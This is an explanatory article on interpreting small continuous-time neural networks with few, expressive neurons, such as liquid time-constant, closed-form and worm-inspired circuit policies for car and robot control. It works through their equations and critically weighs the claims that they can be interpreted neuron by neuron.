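# Interpreting small neural networks with few, highly expressive neurons

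## What it means to interpret a network of few, expressive neurons

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units called neurons. A computer adjusts the numbers in this function, using examples, until the outputs are right. Large networks have millions or billions of these numbers, and inspecting them alone tells a person very little about what any one neuron contributes. Since about 2018, researchers at TU Wien (the technical university in Vienna), IST Austria and MIT have built much smaller networks for control tasks such as steering a car. These networks have very few neurons, sometimes fewer than twenty, and each neuron follows a richer internal rule. The researchers argue that a person can then interpret the network neuron by neuron.

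### From an ordinary neuron to an expressive one

An ordinary neuron does one small calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\varphi$:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias turns inputs of 1 and 0.5 into a weighted sum of 1.5. The S-shaped logistic curve then maps that sum to about 0.82. The neuron has no memory, so the same inputs always give the same output. This is also true of a feedforward network, in which signals run only from input to output.

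A recurrent network has loops, so at each step its neurons take in both the new input and their own values from the previous step. The values carried from one step to the next are the network's hidden state. Hasani's doctoral thesis at TU Wien, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes this state as the network's record of its past inputs. Two cars with the same recurrent network and the same camera image may therefore steer differently, because one has just come out of a left-hand bend and the other has been driving straight. An explanation of how either car steers has to include the hidden state as well as the image.

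In the usual recurrent network time moves in ticks. At each tick neuron $i$ jumps to the value $\varphi(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is its weighted sum of current inputs and previous hidden state. A differential equation replaces the jump with a rate of change:

$$\tau_i \frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \varphi(s_i)$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the neuron's current value $h_i$ and the value towards which its inputs push it. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how fast the gap closes. If $s_i$ is constant, the neuron covers about 63% of the distance in one time constant. In driving, a neuron with a time constant of a tenth of a second would follow rapid changes in its input, while one with a time constant of two seconds would average its input over a stretch of road.

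The two kinds of network are closely related. If a computer advances the equation by one step equal to the time constant, the old value cancels and leaves $\varphi(s_i)$, which is the ordinary recurrent rule. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), notes that hardly anyone recognised this relation for decades and that the two research communities developed separately.

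The neurons in the Vienna and MIT work have more parameters than the time constant introduced so far. In the controllers of 2018, each neuron has a capacitance, a leak strength and a resting voltage, as a patch of cell membrane does, and each chemical synapse (a one-way connection between neurons) has its own S-shaped curve where an ordinary network has a single weight. The design became known as the liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron, whose time constant changes with the inputs and the state of the network. "Expressive neuron" is a convenient term for any unit that computes more than a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) states that fewer neurons suffice for complex dynamics because the synapses are nonlinear as well as the neurons.

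A network with few neurons can still behave in complex ways. Razzaq and colleagues describe Randall Beer's analysis, which showed that a continuous-time network of only two neurons can settle at a fixed point (a state in which it stays while its input is constant), oscillate indefinitely, or have two resting states and end up in one or the other depending on where it started. Networks with expressive neurons can also be large. The same survey lists a family of models with liquid-inspired designs that have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. The number of neurons and their expressiveness are separate design choices, and the hope of interpreting a network neuron by neuron depends on having few of them.

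### From a worm to a car

The designers took inspiration from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons and roughly 8,000 synapses, whose wiring biologists have mapped in full. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) borrowed a small part of that wiring, the tap-withdrawal circuit, which makes the worm move forwards or backwards when somebody taps its dish. They kept the connections as they are in the animal and used a random search to tune their strengths and other parameters. They used the circuit, which had 11 neurons and 28 synapses, to balance a pendulum, rock an underpowered car up a hill and park a wheeled robot.

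Lechner and colleagues then plotted the voltage of every neuron during a run and assigned roles to the neurons. In the parking circuit, AVB controlled the left turn and AVA the right turn, while AVD had a higher voltage in right turns than in left turns. On the pendulum, two groups of neurons opposed each other, one keeping the pole from falling left and the other from falling right, much as two halves of the circuit compete in the worm. The division was less clear in the mountain-car circuit, where AVA and AVB were not fully opposed. They called the result interpretability "at the cell level".

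A few numbers can describe a parking robot's position and heading, but a camera produces thousands of pixels per frame, far too many for such a small circuit. The driving network in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2020) therefore has two parts. The encoder, a conventional convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image), reduces each frame to a short list of features. The controller, a small recurrent network with 19 neurons and 253 synapses, turns those features into a steering command.

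The designers stated their claim of interpretability most plainly in IST Austria's announcement, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020). Hasani says there that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this degree of interpretability is impossible in larger deep learning models.

A network with few neurons is appealing because a person can look at the activity of every one. Nineteen traces fit on one sheet of paper, while a million would be too many to inspect. In his thesis, Hasani gives five reasons why recurrent networks are difficult to interpret: their size, inputs with very many dimensions, parameters entangled with those inputs, strong nonlinearity, and the feedback loop. A 19-neuron controller solves the problem of size, but it handles the many-dimensional input only by leaving it to the encoder. The entanglement, nonlinearity and feedback all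 remain, and expressive neurons add to the nonlinearity by design.

The encoder also limits the claim. *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, MIT CSAIL's version of the announcement, explains that the encoder decides which regions of the image are interesting and important, though it also quotes Alexander Amini as saying that the encoder "has nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle". If the encoder drops the lane marking, no controller behind it can use that marking to steer. The two parts were also trained together, so the encoder's features are whatever helped the pair imitate human drivers, and none of them is labeled.

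### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Whether the 2020 claim is true depends on what interpretability means. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers routinely call their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and asked them to define the term first. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Three senses matter for small networks, and a network can be interpretable in one sense but not another.

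Simulatability is the strictest sense of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that no class of model is inherently simulatable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. He also notes that a large model can need only a short computation, as when a decision tree is enormous but the path from its root to a leaf is short.

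A continuous-time circuit is the opposite case, because its description is short but running it takes many steps. For the 2018 parking circuit, one update means computing 28 synaptic currents and then the new voltages. A patient person with a calculator could do that, but the circuit needs another update at every time step until the robot has parked. The driving network has 253 synapses to compute per update, and the encoder has to process the frame first. IST Austria reports 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole system. If each synapse has four parameters, as in the 2018 model, the controller's connections account for about a thousand of them. Nobody will simulate the whole driving system by hand, so under this meaning the claim fails for the system and is doubtful even for the controller.

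Instead, the designers plainly meant that each neuron has a role one can name. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires every part of the model, including each input, to have an intuitive explanation. The parking robot meets the condition on inputs because its four sensory neurons receive a start signal, two coordinates and a heading. The driving controller, however, receives learned features without names, and saying that a neuron responds to feature 14 explains little until somebody has worked out what feature 14 is.

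The names given to neurons also have to distinguish them from one another. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) trained fully connected 19-neuron networks to keep a simulated car in its lane. One of their measures is the correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's steering output, which follows the curve of the road. They count a high correlation as a sign of interpretability, and their most elaborate model averaged 0.77 on winter roads. A high correlation does make a neuron's activity easy to read, but if all nineteen neurons followed the curve of the road, they would share one name, and an observer would know little about how their roles differ.

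Faithfulness, the remaining sense, is a property of the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the process behind the model's output, in contrast to a plausible one, which merely convinces people. In the paper's fictional example, a text classifier comes with a display that is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer. The display actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the display than without it, because highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, but the highlights don't show what the classifier used.

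The roles in the parking circuit raise the same question. AVD's voltage is high in right turns, but the plot would look the same whether AVD controls the turning phases or merely follows them. Telling these apart requires an intervention, such as freezing AVD and checking whether the robot still turns right. Small networks have an advantage here. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can assess faithfulness in language models only through proxies, because they cannot observe the decision process directly. In a 19-neuron controller, they can record every voltage and current and silence each neuron in turn. A sentence summarizing the recording is still an approximation and has to be tested.

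Jacovi and Goldberg write that when a model is supposedly interpretable by design, this is only a claim until somebody has verified it, and the model's explanations must pass the same tests as any others. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism that assigns visible weights to parts of the input. Many took those weights for an explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what the model computes. Hasani's thesis, which dates from the same month, cites attention as a design that makes a network's decisions easier to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree, because an explanation may be faithful enough for one task, or for one region of inputs, and useless elsewhere. This approach suits a controller that behaves differently on straights and in bends.

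The thesis defines interpretability much more broadly. Hasani first says that one model is more interpretable than another if people can better comprehend its internal dynamics, decision-making and predictions, which is close to everyday usage. He then settles on a broader definition of interpretability, as the method of investigating whether a model achieves causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. He uses "auditability" as a synonym.

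These are good properties for a car's controller to have. Lipton lists several of them too, but as reasons people ask for interpretability, and this difference affects what counts as evidence for it. A network that stays in its lane when an experimenter adds noise to the camera image has shown that it tolerates noise, which an opaque network might do equally well, yet the broad formula treats this as evidence about interpretability. An interpretable model can also be easy to game. Lipton mentions that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, expressly because it is interpretable, and that borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. Hasani himself counted interpretability and robustness as separate advantages in the 2020 announcement, and this narrower usage is the one that lets an experiment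 count against the claim that a network is interpretable.

Judging the claim requires following such a network from its construction onwards. The designer first chooses the equation that each neuron obeys, which fixes how much a single neuron can compute, and then chooses the number of neurons and the wiring between them. After training, an analyst traces a steering command back to the image, looks for the role of each neuron, tries to restate the controller as rules or a short program, and studies how its hidden state changes as a whole. The analyst then tests these explanations with interventions and, where the mathematics allows, proofs. The comparison with large networks comes last, because judging Hasani's statement that large networks cannot offer the same insight requires tested explanations of both small and large networks.

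## Choosing the neuron model

The equation of an LTC neuron comes from neuroscience, where researchers model the membrane of a nerve cell as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) derives both the ordinary continuous-time recurrent network and the LTC network from this model. The derivation is short and explains what each parameter does, which is necessary for interpreting the neuron.

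### From the membrane to the time constant

Current flowing into a capacitor changes its voltage. For a neuron with voltage $x$ and capacitance $C$, the current has two parts, a leak and the current from the synapses:

$$C\frac{dx}{dt} = I_{\text{leak}} + I_{\text{syn}}$$

The leak current pulls the voltage $x$ back to a resting value $e_l$. By Ohm's law, this current equals $g_l(e_l - x)$, where the conductance $g_l$ measures how easily current passes through the membrane. A neuron without synapses therefore returns to rest with a time constant of $C/g_l$, where $C$ is the membrane's capacitance.

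Nerve cells have two kinds of synapse. An electrical synapse joins two cells directly, so its current depends on the difference between their voltages. If the sending neuron has voltage $y_j$, the current is $g_j(y_j - x)$, with a constant $g_j$. A chemical synapse works through a transmitter, which the sending cell releases and which opens channels in the membrane of the receiving cell:

$$I_j = g_j\,\sigma(a_j y_j + b_j)\,(e_j - x)$$

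Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and $\sigma_j = \sigma(a_j y_j + b_j)$ is the share of open channels. The constant $g_j$ is the conductance with every channel open, and $e_j$ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which current through the synapse stops.

Farsang and colleagues set $C$ to 1. Collecting the terms in $x$ then gives, for electrical synapses,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\Big(g_l + \sum_j g_j\Big)x + g_l e_l + \sum_j g_j y_j$$

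and for chemical synapses,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\Big(g_l + \sum_j g_j\sigma_j\Big)x + g_l e_l + \sum_j g_j\sigma_j e_j$$

In both equations the time constant is one divided by the sum in brackets. With electrical synapses that sum is constant, so the neuron always responds at the same speed. With chemical synapses the sum includes the $\sigma_j$, so the time constant changes with the inputs. Real cells also limit their total conductance. When Farsang and colleagues add curves that impose such limits, the electrical version becomes the ordinary continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), whose time constant is fixed.

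### A worked example

Suppose that the resting voltage is 0 and that all the synapses share one reversal potential $A$. Writing $1/\tau$ for the leak conductance and $f$ for the total conductance of the open channels turns the chemical equation into

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\Big)x + fA$$

*Liquid Time-Constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) uses this form, where $f$ may be any small neural network that takes the inputs and the other neurons' states. The time constant is $\tau/(1 + \tau f)$.

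Let $\tau$ be 1 second. With no input, $f = 0$, so the time constant is 1 second and the voltage drifts back to 0. A strong input that raises $f$ to 4 makes the sum in brackets 5, so the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds. The voltage then settles at $4A/5 = 0.8A$, where $dx/dt = 0$.

The neuron's voltage therefore rises faster than it falls. If $A = 1$ and the voltage starts at 0, the strong input raises it to 0.51 in 0.2 seconds and to 0.79 in one second. When the input stops, the voltage takes another second to drop to 0.29. In a car, such a neuron could respond to a bend almost immediately and still retain some of that response a second later. A neuron with an electrical synapse of conductance 4 has a time constant of 0.2 seconds in both directions, so its response to the bend fades as quickly as it builds up.

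A single synapse cannot change the neuron's speed without also changing its resting point, because $f$ appears in both terms, but two opposed synapses can. If one has a reversal potential of 1 and the other of −1, and each has an open conductance of 2, the time constant is again 0.2 seconds but the voltage settles at 0. An analyst who looks only at the voltage would think this neuron was idle, when its two inputs are cancelling each other and its voltage can change five times as fast as an idle neuron's.

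Hasani and colleagues prove that the time constant and voltage stay within limits when $f$ is an S-shaped function. The time constant never exceeds $\tau$ or falls below a minimum set by the largest possible $f$. The voltage stays between the lowest and highest reversal potentials, a range extended to include 0 if necessary, however large the inputs grow. The proof does not cover the hyperbolic tangent, which the paper's algorithm also allows. This function ranges from −1 to 1, and $f = -0.5$ would stretch the time constant in the example to 2 seconds. A negative $f$ also cannot represent a membrane's conductance, which is never negative.

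### What the chemical synapse buys

To measure expressive power, Hasani and colleagues gave untrained networks with random weights the same input, a point moving once around a circle. They projected the neurons' activity onto a plane and measured the length of the path it traced, reasoning that a longer path means a more complex transformation. In one configuration, the path was 49 units long for the LTC network, 14 for the CT-RNN and 19 for a neural ODE, a model in which an unrestricted neural network computes the rate of change.

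Razzaq and colleagues nonetheless rank the LTC network below the neural ODE in expressiveness. The two results are compatible because a neural ODE's rate of change can take any form, including the LTC form, but a random neural ODE may still trace a simpler path than a random LTC network. LTC networks and CT-RNNs can both approximate any smooth dynamical system with enough neurons. They differ in how many neurons they need, and random networks give only indirect evidence about that.

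In 2024, Farsang and colleagues compared five controllers trained on recordings of human driving. Each controller took its input from the same kind of convolutional encoder and ran in a simulator 125 times for each season and noise level. Some controllers had the sparse four-layer wiring of a neural circuit policy (NCP), and in others every neuron connected to every other.

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Error, weighted towards bends | Crashes in summer, heavy noise | Correlation with the road, summer |
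|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 0.011 | 11% | 0.66 |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 19 | 482 | 0.015 | 20% | 0.65 |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 0.012 | 5% | 0.57 |
| LTC, all-to-all | 19 | 6,365 | 0.010 | 18% | 0.66 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all | 64 | 8,320 | 0.018 | 68% | 0.40 |

With 19 neurons and identical wiring, chemical synapses lowered the error in bends and almost halved the crashes. How closely the neurons' activity followed the road differed by only 0.01, which is small next to the spread of about 0.3 between neurons. Farsang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair, since the LTC network has almost four times as many parameters as the CT-RNN. When they gave the CT-RNN 64 neurons to match the LTC network's parameter count, it crashed less often than the LTC network in summer but slightly more often in winter (3% of runs against 1%).

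The table supports the conclusion that chemical synapses let a designer get the same ability from fewer neurons, but not Farsang and colleagues' broader conclusion that they improve robustness and interpretability. The worst network, the all-to-all CT-RNN, differs from the LTC networks in both size and synapses, and the comparison includes no 19-neuron all-to-all CT-RNN to separate the two causes.

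More expressive neurons need more parameters. The model with chemical synapses has four fitted parameters per synapse ($g_j$, $a_j$, $b_j$ and $e_j$) and three per neuron, while the model with electrical synapses has one per synapse and two per neuron. The sparse LTC network has on average 96 parameters per neuron, compared with 29 for the 64-neuron CT-RNN.

### Which parameters a person can read

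Each of the four parameters of a chemical synapse has a physical meaning, and the reversal potential has the most useful one. *On the Benefits of Biophysical Synapses* (Lemmel and Grosu, 2022) explains that in nerve cells, a reversal potential of 0 millivolts makes a synapse excitatory and one of −90 millivolts makes it inhibitory. The cell's voltage lies between these values, so an excitatory synapse always raises it and an inhibitory one always lowers it.

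The gate is nearly as easy to interpret. A synapse with $a_j = 10$ and $b_j = -5$ acts as a soft switch with a threshold of 0.5. It is 12% open when the sending neuron's value is 0.3, half open at 0.5 and 88% open at 0.7.

These readings need some care in a trained network. If training gives a synapse a reversal potential of 0.2 and the receiving neuron ranges from −1 to 1, the synapse raises the voltage when it is below 0.2 and lowers it when it is above, so neither "excitatory" nor "inhibitory" fits. A negative $a_j$ makes the gate open when the sending neuron's voltage falls, which reverses the effect of an "excitatory" synapse. The absolute size of a conductance also means little, because doubling a neuron's capacitance and all its conductances leaves its behaviour unchanged. Only the ratios between them are informative. The threshold also means little when $y_j$ is one of the encoder's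 unnamed features.

Lemmel and Grosu prove a theorem, which they label "Interpretability", that each LTC neuron is a linear regression whose weights depend on the state of the network. At any moment, the rate of change of the neuron's voltage is a sum of the distances between that voltage and the reversal potentials, weighted by the open conductances. This helps in interpreting a single moment of a drive, but it is less helpful over a whole bend, because the weights change as the car turns and they contain all the nonlinearity. Most smooth functions can be written as a sum with changing weights, so calling a neuron linear is informative only while its weights stay roughly steady.

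### Doing without an equation solver

A computer has to advance a differential equation in steps, and LTC equations make this expensive because parts of the network change much faster than others. The simplest solver, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step. In the worked example with $f = 4$ and $A = 1$, steps of one second take the voltage from 0 to 4 and then to −12, although the true value never passes 0.8. Hasani and colleagues therefore designed a solver that uses the new voltage in place of the old one in the leak-like term:

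$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x + \Delta t\, fA}{1 + \Delta t\,(1/\tau + f)}$$

With the same long steps, this gives 0.67 and then 0.78. The result is stable but still rough, so users usually divide each step into several smaller ones, which takes more computation.

The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) avoids that cost, which was its main purpose, as *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) notes. A closed form is a formula that gives the voltage at time $t$ directly. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, derive one for a single neuron with one input $I$ and no connection to itself. They write $w$ for $1/\tau$ and begin by adding a constant, $wA$, to the LTC equation:

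$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(w + f)\,x + (w + f)A = (w + f)(A - x)$$

The added term makes the equation easy to solve, because the gap between $x$ and $A$ now simply shrinks at the rate $w + f$. The solution still contains an integral of $f$ over the whole history of the input. To remove it, Hasani and colleagues use only the latest input and multiply by a correction factor:

$$x(t) \approx A + (x_0 - A)\,e^{-[w + f(I(t))]\,t}\,f(-I(t))$$

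They prove that the error of this second step is at most $|x_0 - A|e^{-wt}$. With $w = 1$ per second, the error is at most 37% of $|x_0 - A|$ after one second and 5% after three.

The proof does not cover the first step, which changes the neuron's behaviour more. In the worked example with $f = 4$, the altered neuron settles at $A$ instead of $0.8A$. With no input, it still moves to $A$, while the original returns to 0. Hasani and colleagues admit that the constant may seem to alter the dynamics profoundly, but judge from an experiment that its effect is marginal. They put the parameters of the trained 19-neuron driving controller into the closed form and compared the output neuron's trace with the original. The mean squared error was 0.006.

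That is decent evidence that the change preserves the steering output. To interpret the controller, an analyst also needs the change to preserve the other 18 traces, but the published comparison covers only the output neuron. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) adopts the same added term and calls its effect negligible based on the earlier analysis. Razzaq and colleagues mention a later alternative by Cantini and others, who rework the exact closed form and compute it recursively to any desired precision.

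The CfC network that people actually train is a further step away from the LTC neuron. The exponential in the formula made training difficult, so Hasani and colleagues replaced it with a logistic curve, and they replaced the constants with neural networks:

$$x(t) = \sigma(-f\,t)\;g + \big[1 - \sigma(-f\,t)\big]\,h$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three networks that share their first layers and all take the input and the previous state. The result is a weighted average of $g$ and $h$. The two have equal weight at $t = 0$, and if $f$ is positive, the weight shifts to $h$ as time passes. With $f = 4$, $h$ has 88% of the weight after half a second.

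This design is faster than LTC and often more accurate. The preprint *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, in which one pass through the training data took 0.08 minutes with CfC and 0.78 with LTC, and CfC had a slightly lower error. In a test on film reviews, CfC classified 85.9% correctly and LTC 61.8%. A better way of solving the same equation could hardly produce a gap of 24 points, so CfC is best thought of as a different model derived from the LTC neuron.

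CfC's parameters are also harder to interpret. There are fewer of them on the driving task (4,184 in the recurrent part, against 6,495 for the NCP), but none is a reversal potential or conductance, and each weight in the shared layers affects $f$, $g$ and $h$ together. An analyst can still follow the activity of each unit and interpret $f$ as a speed. Hasani and colleagues list interpretability among the reasons to choose CfC, but in the same discussion they speculate that inferring causes and effects may be easier with the differential equation.

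### A capacitance that changes

Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu (2024), in *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks*, took the opposite route and added more biology. Their cell, the LRC, starts from the observation that the capacitance of a real membrane varies with the cell's voltage and inputs, while the LTC equation keeps it constant:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \epsilon(w)\,\big[-\sigma(f)\,x + \tanh(u)\,e_l\big]$$

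$$f = g_l + \sum_j g_j\sigma_j, \qquad u = g_l + \sum_j k_j\sigma_j, \qquad w = \sum_j o_j y_j + p$$

The sum $f$ is the total conductance from the chemical equation, and $u$ collects the terms that drive the voltage. The curves applied to them keep both within limits. The new factor $\epsilon$ is the elastance, the reciprocal of capacitance. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an ordinary weighted sum $w$ with its own weights $o_j$ and constant $p$. Depending on the version, $\epsilon$ is either the logistic function of $w$ or a symmetric bump, $\sigma(w + k) - \sigma(w - k)$.

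Because $\epsilon$ multiplies the whole bracket, it changes the neuron's speed but not its resting point. An elastance of 0.5 doubles the time constant, and an elastance near 0 freezes the neuron at its current value. The LTC neuron has no such separate control, because one synapse changes both speed and resting point together.

Slower neurons give smoother outputs, and a computer can update them in one step, while the LTC network needs six. On a lane-keeping task, Farsang and colleagues cut the time per pass through the data from about 10 minutes to 4, and the symmetric version needed about 20 passes, compared with about 60 for the LTC network. The validation loss fell from 0.22 to 0.15, and the fastest change in the output roughly halved. They also prove that for any network with constant capacitance there is an LRC network with a smaller bound on how sharply its output can change. They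 prove this by choosing suitable weights $o_j$, so the result does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

The LRC also makes it easy to test whether each synapse needs its own curve. In the equations above, each synapse has one, so a neuron with ten outgoing synapses has ten thresholds and ten slopes. Alternatively, all of a neuron's outgoing synapses can share one curve. Farsang and Grosu asked whether training would make the separate curves converge anyway. The curves did not converge in the driving controller they examined, where the first neuron ended up with clearly different curves for different targets.

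When each synapse has its own curve, "neuron 1 is active" has no single meaning, because a voltage of 0.3 may open one of the neuron's synapses almost fully and leave another shut. The separate curves did not improve accuracy on this task. The loss was 0.142 with a curve per synapse and 0.139 with a curve per neuron, a difference well within the spread between runs. Separate curves did shorten training, and they raised the cell's score on one of the interpretability measures in winter.

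*Parallelization of Non-Linear State-Space Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2025) presents a later variant that simplifies a different part of the cell. Its Jacobian, the table of how each neuron's state affects every other's, is diagonal, so the neurons in a layer do not act on each other directly. This change is meant to speed up computation by letting a computer process a long sequence in parallel. It also removes the feedback between neurons, one of the difficulties Hasani listed in his thesis, and Farsang and Grosu report no loss of performance compared with the fully coupled version.

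### The gated units, and the count per neuron

The usual alternatives to all these cells are the LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both work in discrete steps and regulate their memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. The LSTM keeps a cell value $c$ and updates it by

$$c_{\text{new}} = F\,c + i\,\tilde{c}$$

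where the forget gate $F$ decides how much of the old value to keep and the input gate $i$ how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}$ to add. A third gate controls what the cell passes on. The GRU has two gates.

The forget gate $F$ is equivalent to a changing time constant. Razzaq and colleagues calculate the time constant as the step length divided by $1 - F$. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $F = 0.9$ gives a time constant of 1 second and $F = 0.5$ gives 0.2 seconds, the same two values as in the worked example. So having a liquid time constant does not distinguish the Vienna and MIT neurons from the LSTM.

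An LTC neuron applies a curve to each synapse and then adds up the conductances, so an analyst can work out how much each one contributes to the total. If the total is 5, the leak may account for 1, one synapse for 3 and another for 1. An LSTM gate adds up all the weighted inputs and then applies one curve to the sum, so the effect of any input depends on the others. An input that adds 2 to the sum raises the gate from 0.50 to 0.88 if the sum was 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it was 4. The LRC lacks part of the LTC neuron's advantage because it passes the total conductance through a second curve.

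The equations also determine how many numbers a person must read for each neuron. The count below assumes 20 incoming connections, the standard forms of the gated units, and the symmetric version of the LRC.

| Neuron model | Numbers per connection | Total for one neuron | What changes its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | 1 | 22 | Nothing |
| GRU | 3 | 63 | Update gate |
| LRC, one curve per neuron | 3 | 66 | Conductance and elastance |
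| LTC | 4 | 83 | Conductance |
| LSTM | 4 | 84 | Forget gate |
| LRC, one curve per synapse | 5 | 104 | Conductance and elastance |

CfC has no fixed parameter count because the designer chooses the size of its three networks. Richer models, such as the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, have far more parameters per unit. The LTC neuron and the LSTM cell have almost the same number, so an LTC neuron is no simpler to interpret by that measure. Its advantage is that each group of four parameters describes one synapse's strength, slope, threshold and direction.

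Whether it helps to use fewer neurons with more parameters per synapse depends on what makes a network hard to understand. Lemmel and Grosu argue that the number of neurons and synapses and the nonlinearity matter much more than the number of parameters. They calculate that 32 fully connected LTC neurons have 4,192 parameters, about as many as 64 ordinary neurons, which have four times as many connections. In their experiments on simulated robots and handwritten digits, giving each synapse its own curve considerably reduced the number of neurons a task required. They present the idea that this makes networks easier for people to understand as a belief, and they did not test it on people.

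Farsang and Grosu offer some support for it. When they enlarged the gated networks to match the LRC network's parameter count, the gated networks became less interpretable by their measures. They suggest that having few neurons forces training to find more meaningful features for each one. However, one of their measures is the neurons' average correlation with the road. Adding a neuron that does something other than track the road lowers this average, even if the neuron's function is perfectly clear.

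## Choosing the wiring and the number of neurons

After choosing the neuron's equation, the designer has to decide how many neurons to use and which of them to connect. The Vienna and MIT researchers copied a circuit from the worm in 2018, designed circuits by hand in 2019, and let a computer draw the connections at random within a four-layer plan for the driving network of 2020. Random wiring doesn't give each neuron an intended role before training, as hand design does, so the analyst has to find the roles afterwards.

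### Wiring a controller by hand

In *Designing Worm-inspired Neural Networks for Interpretable Robotic Control*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019) build circuits from six "design operators", each a relation between two neurons. One neuron can excite another, inhibit it, or share its voltage through an electrical synapse. Two neurons can also become active one after the other, keep each other active, or compete so that only one is active at a time.

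The designer starts from the behaviour. A wheeled robot parks in six successive movements, so its circuit gets six command neurons, linked so that each becomes active after the one before. Movements that exclude each other would get competing neurons, and a movement that has to last would get a neuron that excites itself. For every condition that should trigger a movement, the designer adds an interneuron that excites the right command neuron. Each measurement gets a sensory neuron, which connects only to the interneurons whose conditions depend on it. The robot's heading, for example, goes to the pathways for turning. Each action gets a motor neuron, and each command neuron excites the motor neurons that carry out its movement and inhibits those that oppose it.

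The resulting parking circuit has 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters. A random search adjusted the parameters until the robot followed a reference path. For a robotic arm with seven joints and a gripper, the researchers could train the circuit in parts because they knew what each part was for. They trained the sensory side to recognise when the arm had reached a position and the motor side to move it there, then tuned the whole circuit.

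Hasani writes in his thesis that the design rules make the function of every node in the parking circuit known. This is true of the intended function, but the actual one also depends on the trained parameters. Consider a neuron that excites itself, which the designer has put there as a memory. Suppose it has a leak conductance of 1, a resting voltage of 0, and a synapse onto itself with conductance $g$, a reversal potential of 1 and a threshold of 0.5:

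$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + g\,\sigma(10x - 5)\,(1 - x)$$

With $g = 4$, the neuron has two stable fixed points, at about 0.04 and 0.79. An input that pushes the voltage above about 0.27 switches the neuron on, and it stays on after the input stops. With $g = 0.5$, the only fixed point is close to 0, so the voltage returns there after the input stops. Lechner and colleagues found the same change in their model, where a neuron with a strong synapse onto itself could stay active near −20 millivolts and one with a weak synapse always fell back to its resting voltage. Because the wiring diagram is the same in both cases, an analyst who relies on the designed roles also has to check the trained conductances.

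To show how compact the parking circuit is, the researchers trained conventional recurrent networks to reproduce its outputs. The smallest of these had 943 parameters, 19 times as many as the circuit. The comparison favours the hand-designed circuit, because its own output counted as the correct answer and the researchers tried no conventional network with fewer parameters. The circuit also has three times as many neurons as the smallest LSTM in the test, which had 13 units. If the circuit is easier to understand, the reason is that each neuron has only one job, which required more neurons.

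### The driving network of 2020

These rules require somebody to list the movements and their triggers, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels should make a car steer left. The designers of the driving network therefore kept the four layers but did not assign each neuron a role. The encoder reduces each camera image of 200 by 78 pixels to 32 features, which serve as the sensory neurons. The next three layers contain 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. The published count of 19 neurons excludes the sensory neurons because they only pass on the encoder's output.

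A program draws the synapses as follows:

1. For each sensory neuron, it picks a fixed number of interneurons at random and adds a synapse to each. A virtual coin toss makes each synapse excitatory or inhibitory.
2. If an interneuron still has no input, the program connects it to randomly chosen sensory neurons, giving it as many inputs as the average interneuron has.
3. It repeats both steps between the interneurons and the command neurons.
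4. It adds a fixed number of synapses between randomly chosen command neurons, which creates the network's loops.
5. It connects the motor neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.

In the driving network this produced 253 synapses, about half of the 498 that the four-layer plan allows. Connecting all 19 neurons to each other and to all 32 features would take 969. The plan also limits where to look for the network's memory. Signals can circulate only among the six command neurons, so an interneuron can retain information about past inputs only through its own slowly changing voltage.

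### Training and offline errors

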